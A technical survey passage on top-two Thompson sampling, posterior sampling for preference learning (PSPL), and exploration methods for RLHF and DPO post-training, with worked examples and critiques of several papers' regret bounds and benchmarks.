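Posterior sampling is suited to keeping cumulative regret low, but it becomes slow at identifying the best option. When one option has a 99% posterior probability of being best, the learner chooses it 99% of the time and rarely tests the alternatives. Suppose two options give rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner has tried one of them 990 times and the other 10 times. Its estimate of the difference between their mean rewards has a standard error of 0.32, about the same as it would get from 20 trials of each.

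In Top-Two Thompson Sampling, from *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), the best option in the learner's first draw is the leader. With a fixed probability, often one half, the learner tries the leader. Otherwise it keeps drawing until a different option comes out best, and tries that one instead. The learner therefore continues to test alternatives however sure it becomes, and it mostly tests those that could still plausibly be best. A tuned version adjusts the leader's share of the trials as data accumulate.

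*Optimal Best Arm Identification under Differential Privacy* (2025) explains how such rules divide the trials in the long run. The best option gets exactly its intended share, and a rival that has had more trials than it needs isn't chosen as challenger again until the others catch up. Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, extended the guarantees from normally distributed rewards with known variances to any bounded rewards. They also showed that the leader can be the option with the best average so far instead of a random draw. *Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits* (2026) proved that one such rule stops in finite time when rewards are yes or no, and bounded how often it tests each challenger.

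These guarantees apply to learners that stop once they are confident enough. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) reports that, with a fixed number of trials, a top-two rule's probability of choosing the wrong option falls more slowly than exponentially as that number grows, whereas it falls exponentially for methods designed for a fixed number of trials.

A challenger matters even more in duels, because a comparison is useful only if the two policies differ. If a learner is 99% sure which policy is best, two independent draws will differ in only about 2% of rounds. Redrawing the second policy until it differs from the first would make every round a test of the favourite.

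### A rater with limited knowledge

Agnihotri and colleagues combine posterior sampling with an existing set of comparisons in their algorithm PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning). It follows warmPref-PS, which does the same for one-step choices with linear rewards. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents both algorithms.

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Active RLHF via Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, another version of the PSPL paper, describe a rater's competence with two numbers. The true return of a trajectory is ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩, but the rater judges by slightly different weights ϑ. Each weight in ϑ equals the true one plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1/λ. The rater then prefers τ to τ′ with probability

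σ(β⟨ϑ, φ(τ) − φ(τ′)⟩).

The parameter λ measures how well the rater knows the true reward, and β measures how deliberately the rater answers. At β = 0 the rater picks either trajectory with equal probability, and as β grows, the probability of picking the one that looks better under ϑ approaches 1.

More answers from one rater average out the randomness due to β, but not the error in ϑ, which is the same in every answer. In the two-step example, the true weights are 1 for each right move, so RL and LR are equally good. A rater with λ = 2 might believe the moves are worth 1.4 and 0.8, and would then pick RL over LR 65% of the time at β = 1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 10. Unlimited comparisons from one rater would determine ϑ but leave θ uncertain by about 1/λ per weight. The error in ϑ is a persistent bias like the one Shi and colleagues analyse, except that PSPL assumes a particular distribution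 for it.

### From old answers to a policy

PSPL works like this:

1. Start with a normal distribution for the reward weights and a Dirichlet distribution for the transitions from each state-action pair.
2. Update both with the N old comparisons. The answers carry information about the reward, and the states in the old trajectories carry information about the transitions.
3. In each of K episodes, draw two environments independently, compute the best policy for each, run both policies and have the rater compare the trajectories. Then update both distributions again.
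4. At the end, take the most probable transitions and rewards and output the best policy for them.

The old comparisons determine where the learner explores. If they were all between RR and LL, the new ones will often be between RL and LR, as with RPO's random draws.

In principle, old trajectories can be informative even without answers about which is better. If a skilled person produced them and they go right, that is evidence that going right earns more reward. Agnihotri and colleagues include a term for this evidence in the exact formula for the prior, but treat it as a constant in the practical version because they make no assumptions about who produced the data.

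The third step of PSPL is the loop of DPS, although Agnihotri and colleagues describe PSPL as a top-two algorithm. The learner makes two independent draws from the same beliefs and does not redraw when both lead to the same policy. The paper calls the samples "non-identical", which is true of almost any two draws from a continuous distribution, but two slightly different reward functions often have the same best policy. Late in learning, PSPL therefore mostly compares the leading policy with itself. Such a comparison can still be useful, because random transitions can produce two different trajectories from one policy, but it is rarely the best test of that policy.

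The proof also requires plain posterior sampling, because one step assumes that the drawn environment and the true one have the same distribution given the data. A redrawn challenger would not satisfy this assumption. PSPL's additions to DPS are the model of the rater, the formal use of old comparisons and the focus on the final policy.

### Random weights instead of exact draws

With logistic answers, the exact distribution of the reward weights has no simple formula. Agnihotri and colleagues replace exact draws with a form of bootstrapping. The most probable values of θ, ϑ and the transitions minimize a loss with three parts. One part measures how badly ϑ fits the new answers, and another how badly it fits the old ones. The third keeps the estimates near the prior and includes the term

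(λ²/2)‖θ − ϑ‖²,

which ties the true reward to the rater's version of it. The tie is tighter for a more knowledgeable rater. With several raters, the learner adds separate terms for each, using each one's β and λ.

To imitate a random draw, the learner randomly changes this loss before minimizing it. It keeps each new answer with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, and it shifts the prior by a random amount. Leaving out some answers hardly changes the estimate of a weight when hundreds of answers bear on it, but the estimate varies a lot when only two do. The learner does this twice per episode, once for each policy. Its final policy comes from one more randomized fit rather than from the most probable values.

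The spread of these draws only roughly matches that of the exact posterior. With many answers, each kept with probability p, leaving answers out produces a variance of about (1 − p)/p times the exact posterior's. This ratio is two thirds for old answers and one third for new ones, so as new answers come to dominate, the learner explores less than it would with exact posterior sampling. Agnihotri and colleagues chose the two probabilities because they performed best.

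### The regret bound

For a fixed set of old comparisons, the stated bound on simple regret is of order √(S²AH³/K), leaving out logarithms. In full, again without logarithms and constants, it is

√(δ₂ · S²AH³ / K).

Here δ₂ bounds the probability that a policy chosen from the old data alone is not the best one. The rest measures what the learner still has to find out:

- SA is the number of state-action pairs whose transitions it must learn.
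- The other factor of S arises because each pair can lead to any of S next states.
- H³ reflects that an error at one step can cost up to H, that there are H steps at which to make one, and that each episode also supplies H steps of data.
- K is the number of new episodes.

With S = 10, A = 4, H = 5 and a target of 0.5, the bound gives 200,000 comparisons if the old data do not help (δ₂ = 1). This is a third of the figure for RPO.

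In posterior sampling, the drawn policy's value in the drawn environment equals, on average, the best policy's value in the true environment. The drawn policy's average shortfall from the best policy is therefore how much lower its value is, on average, in the true environment than in the drawn one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this into the probability that the policy is wrong and the average squared difference between its two values. The first factor is at most δ₂, because further data never raise this probability on average. The second gives S²AH³/K.

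### Where the proof falls short

A policy can do worse than the learner predicted because the learner is wrong about the transitions or the rewards. The appendix bounds only the transition error and drops the difference between the drawn and true rewards without justification. The rate therefore reflects only the error from learning the transitions, which is why the bound has no factor of κ and does not depend on the number of reward features, unlike the guarantees for methods that estimate a reward.

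An example with two actions and no transitions to learn shows that the missing part can't be zero. Suppose the learner's initial belief about each action's reward is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a single rater answers all the comparisons. Even if the learner finds out the rater's ϑ exactly, it picks the worse action 25% of the time at λ = 1, 3% at λ = 10 and 0.6% at λ = 50. More comparisons don't reduce these error rates, but the stated bound goes to zero as K grows, whatever λ is.

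The proof of the 1/K factor is also flawed, because it assumes that every state-action pair has more than 4H expected visits in every episode, although an episode has only H steps. A correct proof would have to add up visits over many episodes, and its result would depend on how often the learner's policies reach each pair. The appendix adapts a proof from DPS that the learner keeps returning to every reachable pair, but that proof gives no rate.

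### Does a better rater help?

The old data enter the bound through γ, an upper limit on how often the rater picks the worse trajectory. The formula in the paper is

γ = exp(−βB√(2 ln(2√d·N))/λ − βΔ) + 1/N,

where B limits the size of a trajectory's features, d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest gap in return among the old pairs. Agnihotri and colleagues explain that γ goes to zero as the rater becomes an expert. In β it behaves as they describe. But as λ grows, the first part of the exponent shrinks towards zero, so γ goes up. A rater who knows more gets a higher error limit.

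The cause is a sign error in the appendix. The line before this formula correctly shows the error probability rising with the rater's ignorance and falling with the gap Δ, but in the formula it falls with both. The table shows the effect in the two-step example, with β = 1, B = 2, d = 2, N = 1,000 and old pairs whose returns differ by at least 1. It uses the limit's original logistic form, which the paper later simplifies to an exponential, and leaves out the 1/N.

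| Knowledge λ | Error limit as printed | With the sign corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.27 | 0.27 |

With the correct sign, a better rater lowers the limit towards 27%, the error rate of a Bradley–Terry rater at a gap of 1. But the limit falls below one half only when λ exceeds about 8. That threshold rises slowly with N, so for a fixed rater, the corrected limit eventually becomes useless as the dataset grows.

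The paper also defines an error as an answer that departs from the rater's own score, which uses ϑ. By this definition, a rater with a large β almost never makes an error, even if the rater is completely mistaken about the reward. The learner needs answers that agree with θ, but this definition only measures how consistently the rater follows ϑ.

### What the old data must cover

According to the paper, δ₂ is

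2·exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4),

so the regret bound shrinks exponentially as N grows. With 100 old comparisons and γ = 0.12, it falls by a factor of about 5,000. The formula gives the same factor for an environment with ten states and for one with a million, although 100 comparisons can't contain information about most of a million states. (Its first term also falls as the rater makes more errors. Redoing that step gives 2·exp(−N(1 − 3γ)²/4), which requires γ to be below a third.)

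The number of states is missing because the proof bounds the chance of picking a wrong action as if all N old comparisons had passed through each state. For each state at each step, the learner counts how often each action appears in preferred trajectories, subtracts how often it appears in rejected ones, and picks the action with the highest net count. If only 1% of the comparisons pass through a state, the learner needs roughly a hundred times as many, and if none do, it has to guess.

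Regret therefore vanishes as old data accumulate only if the data cover the best policy, which means that in every state this policy visits, the old trajectories must take its action with some minimum probability. Agnihotri and colleagues assume that the learner can reach every state and that the best policy visits each one, but neither assumption concerns the old data. For one-step choices, their appendix gives a bound that depends on coverage. If each trajectory contains the best action with probability at least μ, the probability that this action never appears in N comparisons is at most (1 − μ)^(2N). This bound is 0.3% after ten comparisons if μ = 0.25, but still 82% after 100 comparisons if μ = 0.001.

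The data must cover the best action, and that action must also win most of its comparisons. In the earlier choice between a risky and a safe action, the risky one is better on average but usually loses, so its net count is negative and keeps falling as data accumulate. A more deliberate rater makes this worse. PSPL can do better with the same data because it doesn't choose actions by these counts, which appear only in the proof. But it can't recover the sizes of reward gaps from a perfect rater's comparisons, so it must rely on its prior for them.

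### Is it the first guarantee of its kind?

Agnihotri and colleagues describe their bound as the first Bayesian guarantee on simple regret for preference-based reinforcement learning. Agnihotri's thesis omits "Bayesian" and refers to the first simple-regret guarantees in the field. That is too broad, because Xu and colleagues had already bounded simple regret with high probability for PEPS in 2020, and the 2024 guarantee for BSAD covers the exact best policy.

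PSPL was the first to pose and analyse the narrower problem of average performance over the learner's prior, given a set of old comparisons from an imperfect rater, since PEPS and BSAD don't address this combination. But PSPL's proof has gaps, so the problem still lacks an established rate.

### Experiments on small control tasks

The experiments test the bootstrapped version of PSPL, so the faults in the proof don't affect them. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it against DPS and LPbRL on RiverSwim and MountainCar, averaging over five runs. In the main experiment, PSPL had N = 1,000 old comparisons from a rater with λ = 50 and β = 10, and it outperformed both. DPS started with the same old comparisons. LPbRL started with none because its original description has no way to include them, so PSPL's advantage over LPbRL partly reflects the extra data.

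The comparison with DPS is more informative because both algorithms draw their two policies in the same way and have the same old data. PSPL's advantage therefore probably comes from how it fits the answers, with a logistic model and an explicit model of the rater, rather than from a top-two rule.

Regret fell substantially when N, β or λ increased. More old data helped even with a rater at β = 5, whom Agnihotri and colleagues call mediocre. This rater is very good by most standards, choosing the trajectory with the higher score under ϑ 99.3% of the time when the scores differ by 1. The students who judged backflips for RIME agreed with the expert's reward far less often.

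PSPL needs β and λ as inputs, so experiments also tested it with wrong values. In one, the true λ was 1,000, and in another, the true β was 10, but PSPL was given different values. In a third, the rater who produced the old data always picked the trajectory with the higher score, although PSPL assumes random errors. PSPL performed worse as the assumed values moved further from the true ones, but it still outperformed the baselines.

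This robustness matters most for λ. A developer can estimate β from the answers, either by maximum likelihood or from how evenly the preferred actions are spread, since careless answers spread them more evenly. But a single environment provides only one pair of θ and ϑ, and Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate of λ from one pair could have infinite variance. Collecting more data from the same rater can't show that the rater is wrong about the reward.

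They also compared PSPL with DPO and IPO, which fit a policy directly to a fixed dataset of comparisons. PSPL did better on both tasks. They conclude that online learning is necessary for finding the best policy. The result supports collecting new comparisons when the old ones leave gaps. It doesn't show that PSPL collects new comparisons better than other methods would, because neither DPO nor IPO collected any.

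### Images as trajectories

The team also applied PSPL to image generation, using the Pick-a-Pic dataset. It contains over 500,000 examples covering 35,000 prompts. Each example has a prompt, two generated images and a label for the preferred one. The image generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. A trajectory is the full chain of H = 50 steps. The state is the prompt and the unfinished image, the action is the model's prediction of the noise, and a fixed formula gives the next state.

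PSPL took its prior from 50,000 of the labelled pairs. It then ran 100,000 episodes for each cluster of similar prompts, on images compressed to 128 × 128 pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues report that PSPL outperformed the baseline. It took an average of 3.73 hours to train, compared with 3.52 for DPS.

An automated rater answered all the new comparisons in place of people, always picking the image with the higher score. The score was a weighted sum of two existing models, 70% a model of human image preferences and 30% a model of aesthetic quality. The final images were graded with the same score, so the experiment shows how well PSPL optimizes that score but not whether people would prefer the images. The noiseless rater causes no difficulty here, because each step is deterministic and a ranking of images is enough.

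The reward model in this experiment was also very simple, with three features summed over the chain. One measures how well the final image matches the prompt, another the size of the predicted noise at each step, and the third how far along the chain the step is. The third adds up to 25.5 for every chain, so it cancels in every comparison. That leaves two features that can affect the learned preferences, and neither directly measures aesthetic quality. With so few weights to learn, this task is not a strong test of whether PSPL's exploration scales to rewards as complicated as human taste.

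### Who answers the new comparisons?

PSPL has the rater compare a pair after every episode and updates its beliefs before choosing the next pair. Yet Agnihotri and colleagues remark that "online active learning with preference data is not possible" in practice, because developers send raters fixed batches of pairs. A reward model trained on the answers then provides the feedback during online learning. This remark is consistent with PSPL only if the reward model also provides the algorithm's new comparisons, as in the image experiment. A person working at the pace of Christiano's contractors would need about 110 hours to make 100,000 comparisons for a single cluster of prompts.

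If a reward model labels the comparisons, PSPL finds the best policy according to that model, including its mistakes. Agnihotri and colleagues argue for comparisons because learned reward models are vulnerable to misspecification and reward hacking, and using a reward model to label the comparisons brings that vulnerability back. It also loses information, since the model could supply its scores directly instead of one bit per pair.

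Collecting comparisons in batches would be a way to keep people involved. Between updates, a learner can draw many pairs of policies from the same beliefs and send all the trajectories to raters at once. The draws vary most where those beliefs are most uncertain, so one batch would contain a range of useful comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues don't analyse this variant, but LRPO-OD, the related method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, already collects answers in batches with little increase in regret. Batching is much closer to how developers work with raters.

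## Which responses should be compared when post-training a language model?

A language model can write an enormous number of responses to one prompt, and raters will see only a few of them, so how useful a batch of comparisons is depends on which pairs it contains. Post-training also has a slightly different goal from the one discussed so far, because developers want the model to earn more reward without becoming too different from the model they started with.

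### How the goal changes the best policy

A prompt x arrives at random, the model writes two responses, and a rater picks the better one. The simplest description treats the whole response y as a single action. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each token as an action, so the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the response is the trajectory. After the prompt, only the model's choices are random, so both descriptions lead to the same best policy. Conversations with several turns are harder because the user's replies are random too.

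The usual objective subtracts a penalty from the expected reward:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before any preference training. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π_ref, and it grows as π shifts towards responses that the reference model rarely writes. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the β that described a rater's sharpness in earlier sections.) For each prompt, the policy that maximizes J is

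π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model has three possible responses to a prompt.

| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Reference model | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.32 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 |
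| Best policy, β = 0.2 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 1.94 |

At β = 1, the best policy still gives the worst response most of the time. A policy that always writes C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(100) = 4.6, so its J would be −2.6. J is 0.11 for the unchanged reference model and 0.20 for the best policy.

"Finding the best policy" can therefore mean recovering the whole distribution π* or identifying the single best response, here C. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) separates these two goals. The second matters when developers use the learned reward to pick one response from several candidates. It is also closer to best-policy identification in the earlier sections, where the objective had no penalty.

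### The DPO loss

Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

P(y beats y′) = σ(β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π*(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces π* with the model being trained and fits it by maximum likelihood. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

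−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

The model's probabilities thus serve as its reward estimate. In the example with β = 1, the best policy makes C about six times as likely as the reference model does and A about 0.82 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.80 and −0.20, which differ by 2, the true gap in reward between C and A.

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but its derivation depends on deterministic transitions. Xie and colleagues warn that when transitions are random, the formula for the reward no longer holds for each trajectory, so they consider the loss unsuitable without changes.

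### Waiting for a good response to turn up

Developers can get the response pairs for this loss in three ways. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, often with both responses from the reference model. Passive online training draws both responses from the current model, adds the rater's answer to the dataset and updates the model, so the pairs improve as the model does. Active exploration seeks out responses whose quality is still uncertain given the rater's answers so far.

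Xie and colleagues prove that passive sampling can take exponentially long to find a good response, even when only two responses are possible. For any small enough β, there is a reference model for which the passive method, Online DPO, can stay at least 1/8 below the best value of J for the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

Training is difficult when the reference model rarely writes the better response. Suppose it does so with probability p = e^(−1/(8β)), which is about 4 in a million at β = 0.01. Always writing that response incurs a penalty of only β log(1/p) = 1/8, which a reward advantage of 1 easily outweighs. But until the response appears in a comparison, nothing makes the model more likely to write it. A fixed dataset sampled from the reference model has the same problem.

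### Optimism from one extra term

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. Each round goes like this:

1. Draw one response from the current model and a second, ỹ, from the reference model.
2. Have the rater compare them, and add the answer to the dataset.
3. Train the model to minimize the DPO loss on all answers so far, plus α times the sum of log π(ỹ | x) over all the reference responses drawn so far.

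The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the reference model already generates, which leaves more probability for others. It is also a form of optimism, which means acting on the most favourable assumptions that fit the data. The formula for the reward implies that the best achievable value of J for a prompt equals r(x, y) − β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) for every response y.

In the example with β = 1, suppose the learner knows that A earns 0. The best policy writes A 74% of the time instead of 90%, which implies a best value of log(0.90/0.74) = 0.20. A policy that writes A only 30% of the time implies a best value of log(0.90/0.30) = 1.10, so it can be right only if some other response is much better than A. Among policies that fit the rater's answers about equally well, the extra term favours those that imply the highest value. The model then writes the responses implied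 to be much better, and the rater's answers confirm or correct this.

After T rounds, XPO's best policy falls short of the optimum by at most about

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov log|Π| / T).

Here R_max is the range of possible rewards, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C_cov is the coverability from the section on outcome feedback, measured for whole responses. V_max bounds the rewards implied by the candidate policies and is usually similar to R_max. The bound on comparisons doesn't grow as β shrinks, so XPO avoids the exponentially long wait of passive sampling. But the number of comparisons is proportional to e^(4R_max), which is about 55 for R_max = 1 and 485 million for R_max = 5. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss, although the extra term makes this a non-convex problem.

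### Why a weak opponent hides the best response

Xie and colleagues describe the exponential growth of sample complexity with the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling*, which introduces SE-POPO, attributes it instead to the choice of which responses to compare. XPO compares new responses with the reference model's, so it has the same weakness as P2R, which uses a fixed reference trajectory. As training progresses, the new responses win almost every comparison, and the results no longer show which new response is best.

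Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0, a good response has 8 and the best has 9. The good one beats the reference response 99.966% of the time and the best one beats it 99.988% of the time. Telling these rates apart with 95% confidence takes about 28,000 comparisons for each response. If we compare the good response directly with the best one, the best one wins 73% of the time, and about ten comparisons are enough.

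Both responses could come from the current model, as in Online DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that this can make exploration fail when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good responses well. Their theory allows the second response to come from any fixed policy, not only the reference model.

### Replacing the opponent at intervals

SE-POPO divides training into about R_max intervals and keeps the opponent, which the paper calls the sampler, fixed within each one. The first sampler is the reference model. In each round, the current model and the sampler each generate a response, the rater compares the two responses, and the model trains on the DPO loss with a bonus. When an interval ends, the mixture of all its models becomes the next sampler.

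The bonus is the model's predicted chance of beating the sampler. A bonus on reward, as in XPO, can make the learner keep exploring whether a response earns 8 or 80, even though either beats the sampler almost every time. A win probability can't exceed 1, so extra optimism about such a response adds almost nothing to the bonus. Within an interval of T rounds, the total shortfall in win probability is at most of order √(dT), where d is the number of features that describe a pair, and this bound has no exponential factor.

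The remaining step converts win probability back into reward. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* proves that if a response y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where y* is the best response. Against an opponent of similar quality, a small shortfall in win probability therefore means a small shortfall in reward.

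The sampler doesn't start out that good, but a weak sampler is easy to improve on. Suppose it always writes a response with a reward of 0, while the best response has a reward of 9 and beats it almost every time. If an interval ends with a response whose probability of beating the sampler's is within 0.1 of the best response's, that response wins about 90% of its comparisons and so has a reward of at least 2.2. If the sampler then always writes this new response, and is updated the same way after each interval, the next three intervals reach rewards of at least 4.4, 6.5 and 8.0. High accuracy is needed only in the last intervals, when the sampler is already close to the best response and the remaining differences are small.

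The total number of comparisons is of order d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ)/ε², where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. R_max⁷ is 78,125 for R_max = 5 and 10 million for R_max = 10. These factors are large, but XPO's factor e^(4R_max) is over 10¹⁷ for R_max = 10. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in the d features. Bradley–Terry probabilities are generally not linear in the features that determine the reward, so d may have to be much larger than the number of reward features. An appendix extends the result to more general classes, using a different complexity measure.

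### What the benchmarks show

The experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, each with a large batch of comparisons. A separate reward model acted as the rater.

| Method | Win rate, new prompts, same rater | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 8.39 | 2,358 |

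AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench use a different language model as the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 score corrects for the judge's preference for long responses. The model trained with SE-POPO scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2 than Llama 3 405B Instruct, a far larger model that scored 39.3%. Of nine academic tests, SE-POPO did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

The paper argues that developers should judge an algorithm by the rater it trained with, and that scores from other judges offer little insight. By that standard, SE-POPO leads DPO by one percentage point, and the four-point lead comes from an uninformative benchmark. The experiment also simplified the bonus, because computing it in full requires new samples at every training step. The simplified version lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, which may be why the model's responses became longer, according to the paper.

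*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and reported the spread of the results. With the same rater, DPO reached 72.5% ± 0.7 and the method behind SE-POPO 73.2% ± 0.5, so the difference is about as large as the spread. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 36.1% ± 0.6 and the method behind SE-POPO 40.1% ± 0.7.

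They also tested the theory about opponents more directly, with their own algorithm, DEPO. After three rounds, training on pairs from the current model gave a win rate of 92.5% and an average reward of 0.21. Pairing each new response with one from the reference model gave a similar win rate, 91.7%, but an average reward of −2.63. As the theory predicts, win rates against a weak opponent had nearly stopped rising while the reward could still improve a great deal.

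### Does the model need to explore at all?

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, October 2025) seems to make all this exploration unnecessary. It analyses a learner without any bonus. In each round, the rater compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference model. The learner then fits a reward to all the answers so far and switches to the policy that maximizes J for this reward. The learner's regret, measured by J, grows only like log T, whereas ordinary bandit problems have a worst-case lower bound of order √T.

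The penalty helps in two ways. First, it keeps the best policy close to the reference model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula for π* implies that

e^(−1/β) ≤ π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^(1/β).

Every response that the best policy produces often must therefore already have some minimum probability under the reference model, so sampling will eventually produce it. Second, small errors in the reward do little harm. Without the penalty, a slightly wrong reward can make the learner switch completely to a worse response, but with it, the error moves the probabilities only slightly from their optimum, where J is flat. The shortfall in J is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the reward. That squared error falls like 1/t after t rounds, so the total shortfall over T rounds grows at most like log T.

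This result is compatible with the failure of passive sampling, because the regret bound contains the factor e^(1/β). At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, but at β = 0.1 it is 22,000 and at β = 0.01 it is about 10⁴³. For offline learning from the reference model's responses, the number of comparisons needed for a shortfall of ε is about

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. Leaving out log(N/δ)/ε, this is 120 at β = 1, 1.8 million at β = 0.2 and 79 billion at β = 0.1.

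SE-POPO's theorem covers the opposite case. It measures reward without a penalty, so it requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, and it also requires the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference model to be moderate. The two results assume different reward ranges. Wu and colleagues limit rewards to between 0 and 1, so the best response beats the worst at most 73% of the time. For a larger range, the exponent 1/β becomes R_max/β.

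Under the greedy guarantee, finding the single best response would take an extremely large amount of data. Suppose the reference model writes that response 1% of the time, and the goal is to come within 0.1 of its reward. To keep the penalty for always writing it to at most 0.1, β can be no larger than 0.1/log(100) = 0.022, at which point e^(1/β) is 10²⁰. The amount of data actually needed is probably far smaller, since the response appears about once in every 100 samples from the reference model. Wu and colleagues tested the greedy method only on small artificial problems with six responses and β = 1, where optimistic methods had slightly lower regret.

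*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) bounds the regret of greedy sampling with numerical rewards by (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ), which no longer depends on the eluder dimension d, and extends the result to comparisons. The corresponding bound for an optimistic method is the smaller of d/β and √(dT), up to logarithms. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when e^(2/β) is below d. For d = 1,000, this means β above roughly 0.29. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with DEPO at β = 0.03, where these bounds favour explicit exploration, although their rewards are on a different scale.

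If only the top response matters, greedy learning can have an even better rate. Kang proves that in that case, a learner that always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward has bounded total regret, however long it runs. With a fixed dataset, the expected shortfall shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Identifying C as the best response can take far fewer comparisons than estimating that the policy should write C 6.1% of the time.

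This requires the best response to every prompt to beat the others by at least some fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers. This assumption rules out near-ties between good responses, which are common in practice. The constants also depend on the reference model. If that model almost never writes the best response, the dataset contains little evidence about that response, and the exponential decline can be very slow.

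### Pairs whose winner is still in doubt

A developer can sample many responses and choose which pairs to send to raters, instead of changing how the model writes. DEPO measures how well past comparisons cover a new pair. It represents each response by 512 numbers derived from a frozen model's internal activations, then calculates the same uncertainty about a pair that LPbRL uses. It adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the predicted reward gap inside SE-POPO's bonus. DEPO's regret bound still grows exponentially with the size of the reward weights.

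DEPO scored 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.1% for the method behind SE-POPO. On programming problems of medium difficulty, where the response that passed more test cases won each comparison, DEPO solved 18.8%, compared with 15.2% for XPO and 14.5% for DPO. It isn't clear that the uncertainty measure caused these gains. In the simplified objective that Zhang and colleagues optimize, the measure only changes the size of the training updates on responses the learner has already drawn. At the scale they chose, a typical bonus is about 0.02, which changes those updates by at most 2%.

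Coverage measures also don't account for whether the answer is already obvious. Suppose a learner estimates the reward gap between one pair of responses as 3 ± 2 and between another pair as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the winner is clear. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) therefore choose the pair for which the margin of error minus the size of the estimated gap is largest. This difference is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the rater compares the second.

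Their example has d unrelated pairs, one with a gap of ε and the rest with a gap of 1. Choosing by margin of error alone takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². If d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a related but more complicated algorithm, they prove that the main term is within a factor of 1/(8s) of a lower bound, where s is the slope of the logistic function at the largest gap. If the largest gap is 5, s is about 0.0066 and the factor is about 19.

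But Zhao and Jun aim to predict the winner of every pair correctly, which is more than a good policy requires. As in exact best-policy identification, most of the comparisons go to near-ties. If two responses differ by 0.01, Zhao and Jun's rule compares them on the order of 10,000 times. It can also use up comparisons on deciding which of two bad responses is better, even though neither is worth writing. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final language model.

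### Active selection at scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks on top of the reward model each predict the winner of every possible pair, and the rater compares the pair for which these predictions vary most.

Because the networks predict win probabilities, the rule gives low priority to pairs with an obvious winner. If half the networks estimate a gap of 6 and the other half a gap of 10, they all predict a win rate above 99%, so they barely disagree. If half estimate a gap of −1 and the other half a gap of 1, they predict 27% and 73%, so the pair gets a higher priority. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, the rule ranked the pair "positive" and "Neutral." first and the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."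 last.

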